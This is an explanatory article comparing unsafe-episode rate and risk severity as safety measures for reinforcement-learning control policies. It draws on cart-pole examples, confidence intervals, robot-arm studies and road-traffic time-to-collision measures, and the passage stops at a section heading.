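# Risk severity and unsafe-episode rate: measuring how close a control policy comes to unsafe states

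## How a policy's safety is measured, and the two measures defined

A control policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state of a system. For example, it might set how hard a car brakes given the gap to the car in front, or how much power to draw from a reactor given its temperatures. The rule is often a neural network, and engineers often obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to collect more reward over time. A policy can collect plenty of reward and still do dangerous things, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning report a measurement of safety alongside the reward.

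A policy's safety can be measured as the fraction of runs in which something unsafe happens, or as how far the system strays towards danger, averaged over the whole of each run. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports both measures for the same policies, the first as "unsafe episode rate" and the second as "risk severity". The two need not rise and fall together, and a policy with a perfect score on one can have the worst score on the other.

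### The cart and the pole

Both numbers come from an old test problem in which a pole stands on a cart that rolls along a frictionless track. The hinge between them has no motor, so the policy can keep the pole up only by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium, a widely used software library of practice tasks, includes a version called *Cart Pole* that follows a description by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. At each time step, the policy receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and picks one of two actions, a push left or a push right. Lim and colleagues used this version and another in which the policy chooses how hard to push.

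An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Every episode starts with all four numbers close to zero, which puts the pole within about 3° of vertical. It ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps, whichever comes first. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each step. An episode's return is its total reward, which here equals the number of steps the policy lasted, so the highest possible return is 500.

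Return is a poor measure of safety in this task because a step earns 1 whether the pole is upright or at 11.9°. A policy that keeps the pole almost still and one that lets it swing to the edge of a fall every few seconds can both score 500.

A safety score without a return is also inadequate. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), an earlier study of the same task, defined a state as unsafe when the pole leaned more than 20° while the cart was more than 0.3 from the centre. The safest policy in that study never entered an unsafe state but had almost no performance. It let the pole fall over while the cart stayed near the centre, where no state counted as unsafe.

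### Costs, and what a yes-or-no cost leaves out

Training usually accounts for safety through a second signal beside the reward, called a cost. The cost records unsafe behaviour at each step, either as 0 or 1 or as a magnitude. The standard requirement is that the total cost per episode, averaged over many episodes, stays within a set limit. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this constrains only the average and guarantees nothing about any single episode. A policy can meet a limit of one unsafe step per episode if it takes none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth.

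A cost that is only ever 0 or 1 also doesn't show how bad each unsafe step was. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) used such costs for a policy controlling a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant. The policy had to follow electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within limits that changed over time. The researchers therefore added a "mean distance of violation" to measure the size of the breaches, and reported it alongside the share of time the plant spent in breach.

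In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the share of time in breach improved much more than the mean distance. They tested a version of their method that learned how heavily to penalise breaches against several versions that used a fixed penalty. Compared with the best fixed penalty, the learned one cut the share of time in breach by more than half, from 0.33% to 0.15%, but cut the mean distance by only about 8%. Both figures are tiny, and with 30 test episodes the differences may not mean much.

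### Three lines at 7°, 9° and 12°

Lim and colleagues' method learns only from episodes in which the system stays in safe states, so they had to define "unsafe" before training. The cart-and-pole task doesn't define unsafe states, only a point at which the episode stops. They set the unsafe threshold at 9° and counted every state with the pole further than that from vertical as unsafe. For risk severity, they also set a stricter limit of 7°, called the safety margin, from which closeness to danger starts to count. They do not explain why they chose 7°.

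The monitored quantity is the pole's absolute angle, so leaning left and leaning right count the same. Angles below 7° count toward neither measure. A state between 7° and 9° is a near miss, because the pole is past the margin but has not crossed the unsafe threshold. A state between 9° and 12° is unsafe, but the episode continues and the policy may well recover. The episode ends when the angle exceeds 12°.

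Experimenters set these thresholds themselves, and their choices differ. Under the 20° threshold in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, a standard episode could hardly ever become unsafe, because it would end at 12°. The monitored quantity matters too. Both measures depend only on the pole's angle, so a policy that keeps the pole perfectly upright while the cart drifts off the end of the track gets the safest possible score on both, even though it has failed at the task.

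Some hazards have no quantity like the pole's angle to measure. Lim and colleagues also tested their method on a small grid world in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. One could count the episodes that end in a hole, but there is no obvious sense in which one fall is more severe than another. They computed risk severity only for the cart and pole.

### The two formulas

Write θ_t for the pole's angle at step t, and T for the number of steps in the episode. For one episode,

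risk severity = (1/T) Σ max(0, |θ_t| − 7°)

where the sum runs over all the steps. The term inside the sum is the exceedance: the number of degrees by which the pole is past the margin, or zero if it is within the margin. A step at 5° contributes nothing, a step at 8° contributes 1°, and a step at 11° contributes 4°. Dividing by T turns the total into an average per step. Because the episode stops at 12°, the severity of an episode can hardly go above 5°, which helps in judging whether a given value is large. To score a policy, average the severities of its episodes.

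The other measure needs no sum:

unsafe-episode rate = (episodes in which |θ_t| passes 9° at least once) / (all episodes)

Here each episode becomes a yes or a no. One step at 9.1° makes an episode unsafe, and so do 400 steps at 11°.

Both formulas reduce the sequence of angles in an episode to one number, so each loses information. The rate omits the depth, duration, and number of crossings. Risk severity combines depth and duration, so it can't distinguish between them. For example, five steps at 8° and a single step at 12° both add up to 5° of exceedance, so they get the same score in episodes of equal length.

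Lim and colleagues say risk severity captures whether the policy broke the safety boundary, and how severely and persistently it operated "near or beyond unsafe regions". The description of severity and persistence is fair, but the claim about the boundary is true only if "boundary" means the 7° margin. A severity above zero shows that the pole went past 7° at some point, but not whether it ever went past 9°.

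### Three policies, scored both ways

Invented numbers make the difference easy to see. Suppose that three policies each run for ten episodes of ten steps. (Real episodes are longer and start nearer to vertical, but short ones keep the arithmetic simple.)

- Policy A keeps the pole at 5° throughout, except for one step at 9.5° in one episode.
- Policy B holds the pole at 8.5° at every step of every episode.
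- Policy C keeps the pole at 5°, except for five consecutive steps at 11° in one episode.

Policy A has one bad step, which is 2.5° past the margin. Averaged over the ten steps of its episode, this gives a severity of 0.25°. The other nine episodes have a severity of zero, so the policy's mean is 0.025°. Policy B is 1.5° past the margin at every step, so its severity is 1.5° both per episode and overall. Policy C is 4° past the margin at five steps, a total of 20°, so the severity is 2° for that episode and 0.20° on average over the ten episodes.

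| Policy | Unsafe episodes | Unsafe-episode rate | Mean risk severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.025° |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1.5° |
| C | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.20° |

A and C have the same unsafe-episode rate of one in ten. But their risk severities differ eightfold, because A's pole reached 9.5° for a single step and came straight back, while C's spent half an episode within a degree of falling over.

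Policy B has a perfect unsafe-episode rate, better than A or C, but by far the highest risk severity, sixty times that of A. This is possible because the two measures use different thresholds, 7° and 9°. If they shared one threshold, a policy with no unsafe episodes would have zero severity, and the mean severity would equal the unsafe-episode rate times the mean severity of the unsafe episodes. The severity index in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, does equal this product. With two thresholds the equality fails, because an episode made entirely of near misses adds to the severity but not to the count of unsafe episodes.

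Whether B is the worst policy depends on what the 9° line stands for. If harm begins at 9° and nothing below it matters, B did no harm in a hundred steps and the other two did some. But if 9° is a rough guess at where harm begins, or if the real cart will meet bumps that the simulated one did not, B looks much less safe because it stays half a degree from the line. The example doesn't show which of these is right.

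The example does show how much the results depend on where the margin and the unsafe threshold are set. Lowering the unsafe threshold from 9° to 8° raises B's unsafe-episode rate from 0% to 100%, while raising it to 10° reduces A's rate to 0%, the same as B's. Risk severity changes more gradually, but moving the margin can also reverse the order of the policies. B has the highest severity only while the margin is below about 8.4°. With the margin at 9°, the same as the unsafe threshold, B's severity is zero and C's is the highest of the three.

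Real training results show the same kind of split between how often a policy is unsafe and how badly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared ways of adjusting the penalty on unsafe behaviour during training. In a simulated swimming task, changing the adjustment method under one learning algorithm cut the share of episodes over the cost budget from 35.43% to 11.30%, but the average size of the overrun rose from 1.78 to 2.44. The results for that task have no error bars, so the rise may be noise, but it would be hard to call it an improvement.

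### Similar names for different quantities

The measures in that comparison differ slightly from the ones defined above, which is a common problem. "Violation rate" has at least three meanings in the literature. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses it for the fraction of test episodes that ever incur a penalty for breaking a constraint, which is the unsafe-episode rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the fraction of time steps with a positive cost, and lists it next to the total cost and the largest single violation. The reactor study also used a share of time. Both are measures of exposure, which is how much of the time the system spends past a limit.

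*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds up the cost over an episode and counts the episode as a violation only if the total exceeds a limit, which was 25 in most of its experiments. At that limit, an episode with a total cost of 20 is not a violation.

Policy C shows how much the results of these definitions can differ. In this example, each step past 9° has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

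| Where the definition appears | What it divides | Policy C's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues; *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* | Episodes with any unsafe step, by all episodes | 10% |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning*; Sun and colleagues | Unsafe time, by total time, averaged over episodes | 5% |
| *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* | Episodes over the cost budget, by all episodes | 0% with a budget of five, 10% with a budget of four |

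Safety measurements also differ in whether they cover a finished policy or its whole training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, adds up how far each method exceeds its cost budget throughout training. One method, P3O, learned faster than two standard methods on five of eight tasks but had the highest cumulative violation on seven. Violations during training matter to someone who trains on a physical robot, but may not matter to someone who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy.

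Severity measures have a similar problem with their denominators. Risk severity averages over every episode, including those in which the pole never left the margin. The "violation magnitude" in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* averages over only the violating episodes, according to its formula. With this kind of definition, a policy that fails badly in one episode out of a thousand can score worse than one that fails slightly in every episode.

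The results in the same work do not seem to follow the formula, though. In one driving task, 51.85% of episodes exceeded the cost budget of 25, and the average cost over all episodes was 33.49, or 8.49 above the budget. For the average to be that high, the violating episodes must have exceeded the budget by at least 16.4 on average. The table lists 13.55, which is possible only if that average includes the episodes that stayed within budget.

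## The case for counting unsafe episodes

People who count unsafe episodes treat each episode as either safe or unsafe. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) takes a strict version of this view. It defines a safe set, which contains all the states a robot may be in. The first time the robot leaves that set, the paper records a permanent failure and treats the episode as over, whatever the robot does next. All failures count the same, so the only thing left to measure is the probability that the robot gets through a given length of time without failing, which the paper calls the most natural measure of safety.

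The yes-or-no label applies to episodes rather than single states because, with sensor noise and outside disturbances, the same state can lead to a safe episode on one run and a failure on the next. In the paper's toy example, an agent on a grid moves in the intended direction 60% of the time, and otherwise slips to another neighbouring square or stays put. Each run from a given square either fails or doesn't, and the unsafe-episode rate estimates the probability of failure from that square.

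Some requirements apply only to a whole stretch of behaviour. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period must stay under a limit. A single speedometer reading can't show whether the vehicle complied, but a yes-or-no label for the whole period can.

### Why a yes or no might be enough

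The simplest argument for counting unsafe episodes is that some thresholds mark a real change in the world, such as a robot arm hitting a person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that in many settings any forbidden behaviour could end in catastrophe, so the final policy should produce none. By that standard, a violation of any size is a failure, so its size hardly matters.

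The count also has no units. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on six tasks, including a four-legged robot with a speed limit, a quadrotor that had to stay inside a rectangle, and a car in traffic. Nobody can average metres per second, metres and collisions. They gave every unsafe step a cost of 1 instead, and used the same cost limit for all six tasks. Other researchers had used graded costs, such as a car's distance from the edge of the road, but Zhang and colleagues avoided these because someone has to design one for each task. (They reported the share of unsafe steps, not of unsafe episodes, but the argument works for both.)

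Tasks measured on the same scale can still differ in seriousness. Under a standard learning method with no safety constraint, the four-legged robot broke its speed limit on 95% of steps. The car hit something or left the road on only about 4%, but those failures may well be more worrying.

Another argument for counting unsafe episodes is that an average over steps can hide a single dangerous step in a long episode. Suppose a cart and pole run for two 500-step episodes. In the first, the pole reaches 11.9° for one step and otherwise stays within 7°. In the second, it leans at 7.1° throughout. The first has a risk severity of 4.9° divided by 500, or about 0.01°, and the second has 0.1°. The first therefore appears ten times safer, even though the pole came within 0.1° of a fall. The count marks the first episode as unsafe and the second as safe.

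This protection works only within an episode, because a score that combines several rates can again let successes offset disasters. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), an underwater robot learns to follow a pipeline. The training program scores each version of the policy by its success rate, minus half the rate of flipping over and half the rate of coming too close to the pipe, and keeps the version with the highest score. A version that succeeds in 80% of episodes and flips in the other 20% scores 0.7. A version that succeeds in 60% and harmlessly runs out of time in the rest scores 0.6, so the program would keep the one that flips.

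### Limits on the probability of failure

Safety requirements often set a limit on a probability, which engineers call a chance constraint. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the policy must maximize reward while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at or below a chosen bound. The unsafe-episode rate directly estimates that probability. Knowing a policy's risk severity, such as an average of 0.2° past the margin, isn't enough to determine whether it crosses the threshold in fewer than 2% of episodes.

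*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) shows that a chance constraint is also different from a limit on average cost. Suppose an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. If a policy averages at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, then at most 10% of its episodes can be unsafe, because every unsafe episode has at least one unsafe step. But a policy can meet the 10% limit and still average more than 0.1 unsafe steps. Policy C in the earlier example had one unsafe episode in ten, but that episode had five unsafe steps, so its average was 0.5.

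The event whose probability matters need not be a single bad step. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost passes a set amount ℓ:

P(total cost > ℓ) ≤ 0.02

One task is a small frozen lake where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the episode's total, and the limit ℓ is 5.5. An episode fails if it has six or more icy steps, and no more than 2% of episodes may fail.

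They found that the yes-or-no result is a poor signal to learn from. At a 2% failure rate, 98 episodes in 100 contain no failure, and the noise in the estimate grows relative to the estimate itself as failures become rarer. They therefore trained on a substitute taken from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(total cost ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

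Setting λ to ℓ − μ, the gap between the average cost and the limit, turns the left side into the probability of reaching the limit. The right side is at most 0.02 when (ℓ − μ)² is at least 49σ², so the average cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two would be enough. The inequality gives a larger margin because it has to hold for every possible distribution.

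Tangri and Calliess compared this with a method that used the yes-or-no result directly, with 30 training runs per task. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Episodes over the limit: Cantelli | Episodes over the limit: yes-or-no signal | Return: Cantelli | Return: yes-or-no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a limited battery | 0.2% | 3.0% | 81 | 203 |
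| Robot avoiding hazardous areas | 1.1% | 6.0% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Frozen lake | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.67 | 0.96 |

With the Cantelli method, 100%, 87% and 87% of training runs met the 2% limit, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% with the yes-or-no signal. The safer policies earned much less, and some of that loss was unnecessary because a rate of 0.2% is far below the limit.

The same experiment gives a good reason to count failures when testing a policy. For the walking robot, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the average cost. If costs followed a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. Estimating the risk from the average and standard deviation under that assumption would have missed nearly all of it. Counting failures avoids this error because it assumes nothing about the shape of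 the distribution.

Mestres and colleagues had the same trouble with training. Learning tended to stall with the yes-or-no signal, so they used a cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. They then reported the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. Both teams needed a graded quantity to train their policies but judged them by a count.

### What zero unsafe episodes can prove

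The statistics of a count are simple because each episode is a yes-or-no trial, like a toss of a biased coin. If k of N episodes are unsafe, the best estimate of the true rate p is k/N. The textbook 95% interval around it is

k/N ± 1.96 √( (k/N)(1 − k/N) / N )

This interval fails in a case where safety researchers need it, when k, the number of unsafe episodes, is zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that the interval then shrinks to zero width, as if ten safe episodes proved that the policy could never fail.

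The Wilson interval, which that work recommends, avoids the problem by working out the spread from the true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every value of p for which

|k/N − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / N )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. When k is zero, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 3.84/(N + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For ten episodes, the upper end is 28%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) compares automated ways of producing robot policies. It repeats the generation and training ten times for each method and task, and lists the interval for every possible result. One event in ten gives an interval of 2% to 40%.

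In the earlier example, policy B had no unsafe episodes in ten, and the interval for its true rate runs from 0% to 28%. The intervals for A and C run from 2% to 40%. Ten episodes are far too few to show that B is unsafe less often than A or C.

A shortcut for the case of zero failures starts from the probability that N episodes in a row are all safe, which is (1 − p)^N. Find the p that makes this equal to 5%:

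(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If each episode independently has probability p of being unsafe, the chance that N episodes are all safe is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. With 300 clean episodes, the upper bound is 1%. (The Wilson formula gives 1.3%, mainly because it splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval.) Supporting a 2% chance constraint takes 150 episodes without a failure, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million episodes.

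When unsafe episodes are rare, small faults in the test can distort the measured rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* checks for scenes that are unsafe before the robot has done anything, and found 17 in 22,500 episodes, or 0.08%. That is negligible for a policy with an unsafe-episode rate of 10%, but it would be about three quarters of the total allowed under a limit of one in a thousand.

### A robot arm that can pass through pillars

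*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) shows why the count of unsafe episodes has to appear next to the success rate. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not detect. The pillars stood in nearly the same place every time, so the policy could learn to go round them. Hitting one incurred a small penalty at each step, but the arm could pass straight through and carry on. Hao allowed this because, in early trials where a collision ended the episode, the policy learned to collide every time.

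The plain success rate does not measure safety. It stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore used the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without ever touching a pillar, and also reported the collision rate.

Hao trained some policies with an extra penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar and others without it. All of them trained with pillars 3 cm in radius, and Hao then tested them with pillars of up to 5.5 cm. At the training size, safe success rates were similar, at 94.3% with the penalty and 92.5% without. At the largest size, they were 89.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without.

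Hao repeated the training 30 times for each group, tested each resulting policy on 50 goals, and calculated the intervals by treating each training run as a single observation. With 4 cm pillars, the group without the penalty had a safe success rate of 32.9%, with an interval of 20.7% to 45.0%. Pooling all 1,500 episodes into one Wilson interval would give a narrower range of about 31% to 35%. The wider range is appropriate for judging the training method, because episodes from the same trained policy tend to succeed or fail together. The Wilson interval needs independent trials, so it suits a test of one finished policy on fresh random episodes.

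### What the count leaves out

A count leaves out how long each violation lasted. *Alpha* (2026) tests robot arms under language-model control by introducing faults, such as unreachable targets. At the highest fault level, the safety monitor recorded two incidents lasting a total of 602 simulation steps. The count would still be two if each had lasted one step. *Alpha* also reports the duration, and *SafeManip* (2026), another robotics benchmark, lists the share of time in violation and the average number of violating steps as additional measures.

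The unsafe-episode rate also leaves out how bad each violation was. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, developed a method for choosing a series of actions while keeping the rate of violations per action (not per episode) below a set limit. Their example is a trial of a blood-pressure drug in which each new treatment must do nearly as well as the standard one, except in 1% of cases. But they write that "controlling the violation rate alone is not sufficient for most high-risk applications", and name medicine as one of them. In the trial, a 1% rate could mean that a few patients did slightly worse than on the standard drug, or that a few nearly died.

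Repeated violations disappear too, and so does everything short of the threshold, which is why policy B gets a perfect score.

A defender of the count can argue that if the threshold marks where harm begins, only crossing it matters, because a near miss harms nobody. Suppose the pole carries a full glass that spills at 9°. Policies A and C each spilled one glass in ten episodes, and B spilled none. It makes no difference that C leaned further or for longer. The count is right in this case, and risk severity is misleading because it ranks B as the worst of the three.

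The reply is weaker when harm keeps growing past the threshold. If the hinge instead begins to wear at 9°, and wears faster the further the pole leans, C did much more damage than A, but their counts are equal. Adding a second threshold at 10.5° would separate them, because only C crosses it. With enough thresholds, a tester could recover the pole's largest angle in each episode, but not that C stayed there for five steps. Jang and colleagues assume that the first failure is permanent, which fits the glass and the 12° limit that ends the episode. It fits the 9° threshold in Lim and colleagues' experiments less well, because a policy can cross 9°, recover and cross it again.

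Policy B is a harder test, because its perfect score depends on the line staying where it is. Hao's study has a real counterpart, in which the threshold is the surface of a pillar. No threshold could be better placed, since a collision begins exactly there. An arm trained with the TD3 learning algorithm and no penalty for closeness reached every goal without a collision when the pillars were the size used in training, but its closest approach averaged only 8.3 mm. When the pillars' radius grew by 5 mm, the safe success rate fell to 68.2%, and at the largest size it was 5.1%. With the penalty, the closest approach averaged 64.3 mm. The safe success rate at the training size was lower, at 88.7%, because a few training runs never learned to reach the goal reliably, but it was still 85.5% at the largest size. The small clearance at the training size was a sign that the arm trained without the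 penalty would fail with larger pillars, but the count of unsafe episodes was not.

A defender of counting can still reply that the count exposed the failure as soon as Hao tested larger pillars. On this view, the policy was safe among the pillars it had trained with, so testers should widen the range of test conditions. That works if they can guess which conditions will change and can run enough episodes in each. By the 3/N rule, showing that the collision rate is below 1% at each of Hao's six pillar sizes would take 300 collision-free episodes per size, or 1,800 in all.

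## The case for averaging how far a policy goes past its margin

Some harms, such as bearing wear, motor overheating and joint fatigue, build up, and the damage depends on how far the system strays and how long it stays there. Suppose that the pole's hinge wears at a rate proportional to the number of degrees past 7°. The wear in an episode is then proportional to the sum of the exceedances, and risk severity is the wear per step. Over their ten episodes, policy A does 2.5 units of damage, policy C does 20 and policy B does 150. B does the most damage even though it never crosses 9°, because it wears the hinge continuously.

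Averaging also makes sense when nobody knows where harm begins. Suppose a tester thinks the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 7° and 12°. A step at 8.5° then has a 1.5 in 5 chance of being past the limit, and each step's chance is its exceedance divided by 5°. The average chance over all steps is the mean risk severity divided by 5°, which is 0.5% for A, 4% for C and 30% for B, so the tester has good reason to rank B last.

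That is a chance per step, though. When a spill from the glass can't be undone, the outcome depends on the largest angle in the episode, which severity doesn't measure.

### Time past the margin, multiplied by depth

Let n be the number of steps past 7° in an episode of T steps. Multiplying and dividing the formula by n splits it into two factors:

risk severity = (n / T) × (total exceedance / n)

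The first factor is the exposure past the margin, and the second is the mean exceedance while past it. If n is zero, the severity is zero and the second factor is undefined. The same split works for a whole policy if its episodes are equally long, as they are in the example.

| Policy | Exposure past 7° | Mean exceedance while past 7° | Mean risk severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.5° | 0.025° |
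| C | 5% | 4° | 0.20° |
| B | 100% | 1.5° | 1.5° |

B has the highest severity but the lowest mean exceedance, so its severity score comes mostly from how long it stays past the margin. C goes furthest past the margin but doesn't stay there long. The severity column alone doesn't show this difference.

The loss matters when people interpret published results, because a low risk severity can come from a few large violations as well as many small ones. In a 500-step episode, 50 steps at 7.1° give a severity of 0.01°, and so does a single step at 12°, where the pole is about to fall. Lim and colleagues found that their method had a low risk severity at every level of return, and concluded that its violations stay small when they occur. They may be right, but they would also need the exposure to support this. A severity of 0.01° means a mean exceedance of 5° if the pole spent 0.2% of its time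 past the margin, but 0.1° if it spent 10%.

Reporting the mean exceedance alone would be worse, because it can rise when a policy improves. Suppose a ten-step episode has six steps at 5°, two at 8°, one at 9.5° and one at 11°. The four steps past the margin have exceedances of 1°, 1°, 2.5° and 4°, so the mean exceedance is 2.1° and the severity is 0.85°. If more training brings the two steps at 8° within the margin and changes nothing else, the policy is safer and its severity falls to 0.65°. But its mean exceedance rises to 3.25°, because only the deeper violations are left.

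Severity also ignores the order of the steps. Five consecutive steps at 11° give the same score as five scattered across the episode. The score reflects the total time past the margin, but not how long the pole stays there without a break.

### The area under the exposure curve

Exposure depends on which limit the tester chooses. A graph can show all the choices at once, with the limit along the bottom and the fraction of steps past that limit up the side. The curve can only fall from left to right, because a step past 9° is also past 8°. Risk severity is the area under this curve to the right of 7°. Writing E(u) for the fraction of steps past the limit u,

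risk severity = ∫ E(u) du, from u = 7° upwards

To see why, we can consider one step at 9.5° in an episode of T steps. The step is past every limit from 7° to 9.5°, so it raises the curve by 1/T over that 2.5° range. This adds 2.5°/T to the area, the same amount the step adds to the average exceedance.

The ten-step episode with the mixed angles gives the same result both ways:

| Limit | Steps past it | Width of the stretch | Area |
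|---|---|---|---|
| 7° to 8° | 40% | 1° | 0.40° |
| 8° to 9.5° | 20% | 1.5° | 0.30° |
| 9.5° to 11° | 10% | 1.5° | 0.15° |

The areas add up to 0.85°, as before.

This form has two uses that the product doesn't. First, a tester can split the area at the unsafe threshold of 9°, which separates the exceedance between 7° and 9° from the exceedance above 9°. C's severity of 0.20° divides into 0.10° below 9° and 0.10° above. All of B's 1.5° lies below 9°, so B, unlike C, never passes the unsafe threshold.

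Comparing whole curves can also settle a ranking without any argument about limits. A's curve is at 1% from 7° to 9.5°, and C's is at 5% from 7° to 11°, so A's is never higher, and A cannot have a higher severity than C whatever margin the tester picks. The curves for B and C cross at 8.5°, where B's drops from 100% to zero, so the ranking of those two depends on the margin.

### How severity limits the unsafe-episode rate

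A step past 9° is more than 2° past the margin. A cart-and-pole episode lasts at most 500 steps, so one such step adds at least 2/500 = 0.004° to the severity of its episode. Every unsafe episode therefore scores at least 0.004°. If a fraction r of the episodes are unsafe, the mean severity is at least 0.004° × r, even if all the other episodes score zero. Rearranging gives

unsafe-episode rate ≤ 250 × mean risk severity in degrees

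This is a case of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its mean. If a policy has a mean severity of 0.0001°, at most 2.5% of its episodes are unsafe. For the bound to guarantee a rate of at most 2%, the mean severity must be 0.00008° or less. At a mean severity of 0.004° or more, the bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't restrict the unsafe-episode rate.

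The multiplier is the maximum episode length divided by the gap between the margin and the unsafe threshold. For the example's ten-step episodes, it is 10/2 = 5. A's bound is therefore 12.5%, close to its actual rate of 10%, because its one unsafe episode has a single step slightly past 9°. C's bound is 100%, ten times its actual rate.

This bound is pessimistic for a real pole, which usually takes several steps to lean from 7° to 9° and come back. Suppose every crossing included at least five steps, at 7.5°, 8.3°, 9.1°, 8.3° and 7.5°. Those steps exceed the 7° margin by a total of 5.7°, which lowers the multiplier from 250 to about 88.

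Severity puts a much tighter limit on the time spent past 9°. Each step past 9° adds more than 2° to the total exceedance, so the fraction of time spent there is at most half the mean severity in degrees, however long the episodes are. With a mean severity of 0.02°, the pole spends at most 1% of its time past 9°, though every episode could still be unsafe.

The unsafe-episode rate, however, does not put a useful bound on severity. A policy with no unsafe episodes can have any severity from zero to 2°, the value it would have if the pole leaned at exactly 9° throughout. B's severity is three quarters of that maximum.

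Both inequalities hold for any set of episodes a tester has run, but they don't remove the uncertainty about future episodes. After ten episodes with a severity of zero, the true unsafe-episode rate could still be as high as 28%, the same as after any ten episodes with no unsafe ones.

### The same measure in road traffic

Traffic researchers used measures of this form long before Lim and colleagues did. These measures start from the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Smaller values are more dangerous, so the exceedance is how far the time to collision falls below a chosen limit τ.

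In 2001 Minderhoud and Bovy published two measures that summarise this over a journey. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, give formulas for both. Time-exposed time-to-collision is the total time that a vehicle spends at or below the limit. Time-integrated time-to-collision also includes the depth:

TIT = ∫ max(0, τ − TTC(t)) dt

where TTC(t) is the time to collision at time t. Westhofen and colleagues point out that both constructions work for any quantity with a target value, and that dividing the exposed time by the length of the scenario removes its dependence on that length. Applying the integrated version to the pole's angle and dividing by the number of steps gives risk severity.

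The traffic version mixes depth and duration in the same way. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, a driver who spends two seconds at a time to collision of 1.0 second scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. A driver who spends one second at 0.5 seconds scores 1 × 1 = 1. The second driver came much closer to a crash. (The unit is seconds squared, which may be one reason why nobody has much feeling for what a large value is.)

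Westhofen and colleagues think the integrated measure reflects danger more accurately than the exposed time does, but they don't recommend it in general. A researcher can also summarise a journey by its minimum, maximum, mean, median or a quantile, and they write that nobody can yet say which is best, because the experiments comparing them haven't been done.

Porfyri, Kotsi and Mitsakis (2020), in *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment*, used the integrated measure to test hazard warnings on a simulated motorway where one car stops dead and others run into it. They varied how many cars received warnings and how much those cars slowed down, and added up the measure over all vehicles for 15 seconds after the first crash. This sum grows with the number of vehicles, so it suits their comparison, in which every scenario had the same flow of 3,000 cars an hour. Comparing a busy road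 with a quiet one would need an average.

They set τ at 1.5 seconds but report limits of up to 4 seconds in the literature. The car with a time to collision of 2 seconds has no exceedance under the first limit and an exceedance of 2 seconds under the second, so traffic researchers have also had to use an arbitrary margin.

They also have a problem with the monitored quantity itself. The time to collision exists only while the car behind is the faster one. A driver who follows a lorry at a distance of one metre, at exactly the lorry's speed, scores zero. At intersections, Westhofen and colleagues explain, simple models of motion often predict no collision at all, because two vehicles whose paths cross rarely reach the same point at precisely the same moment. Averaging can't repair this. (Whether low times to collision predict real crashes is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

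### Safety Gym and what replaced it

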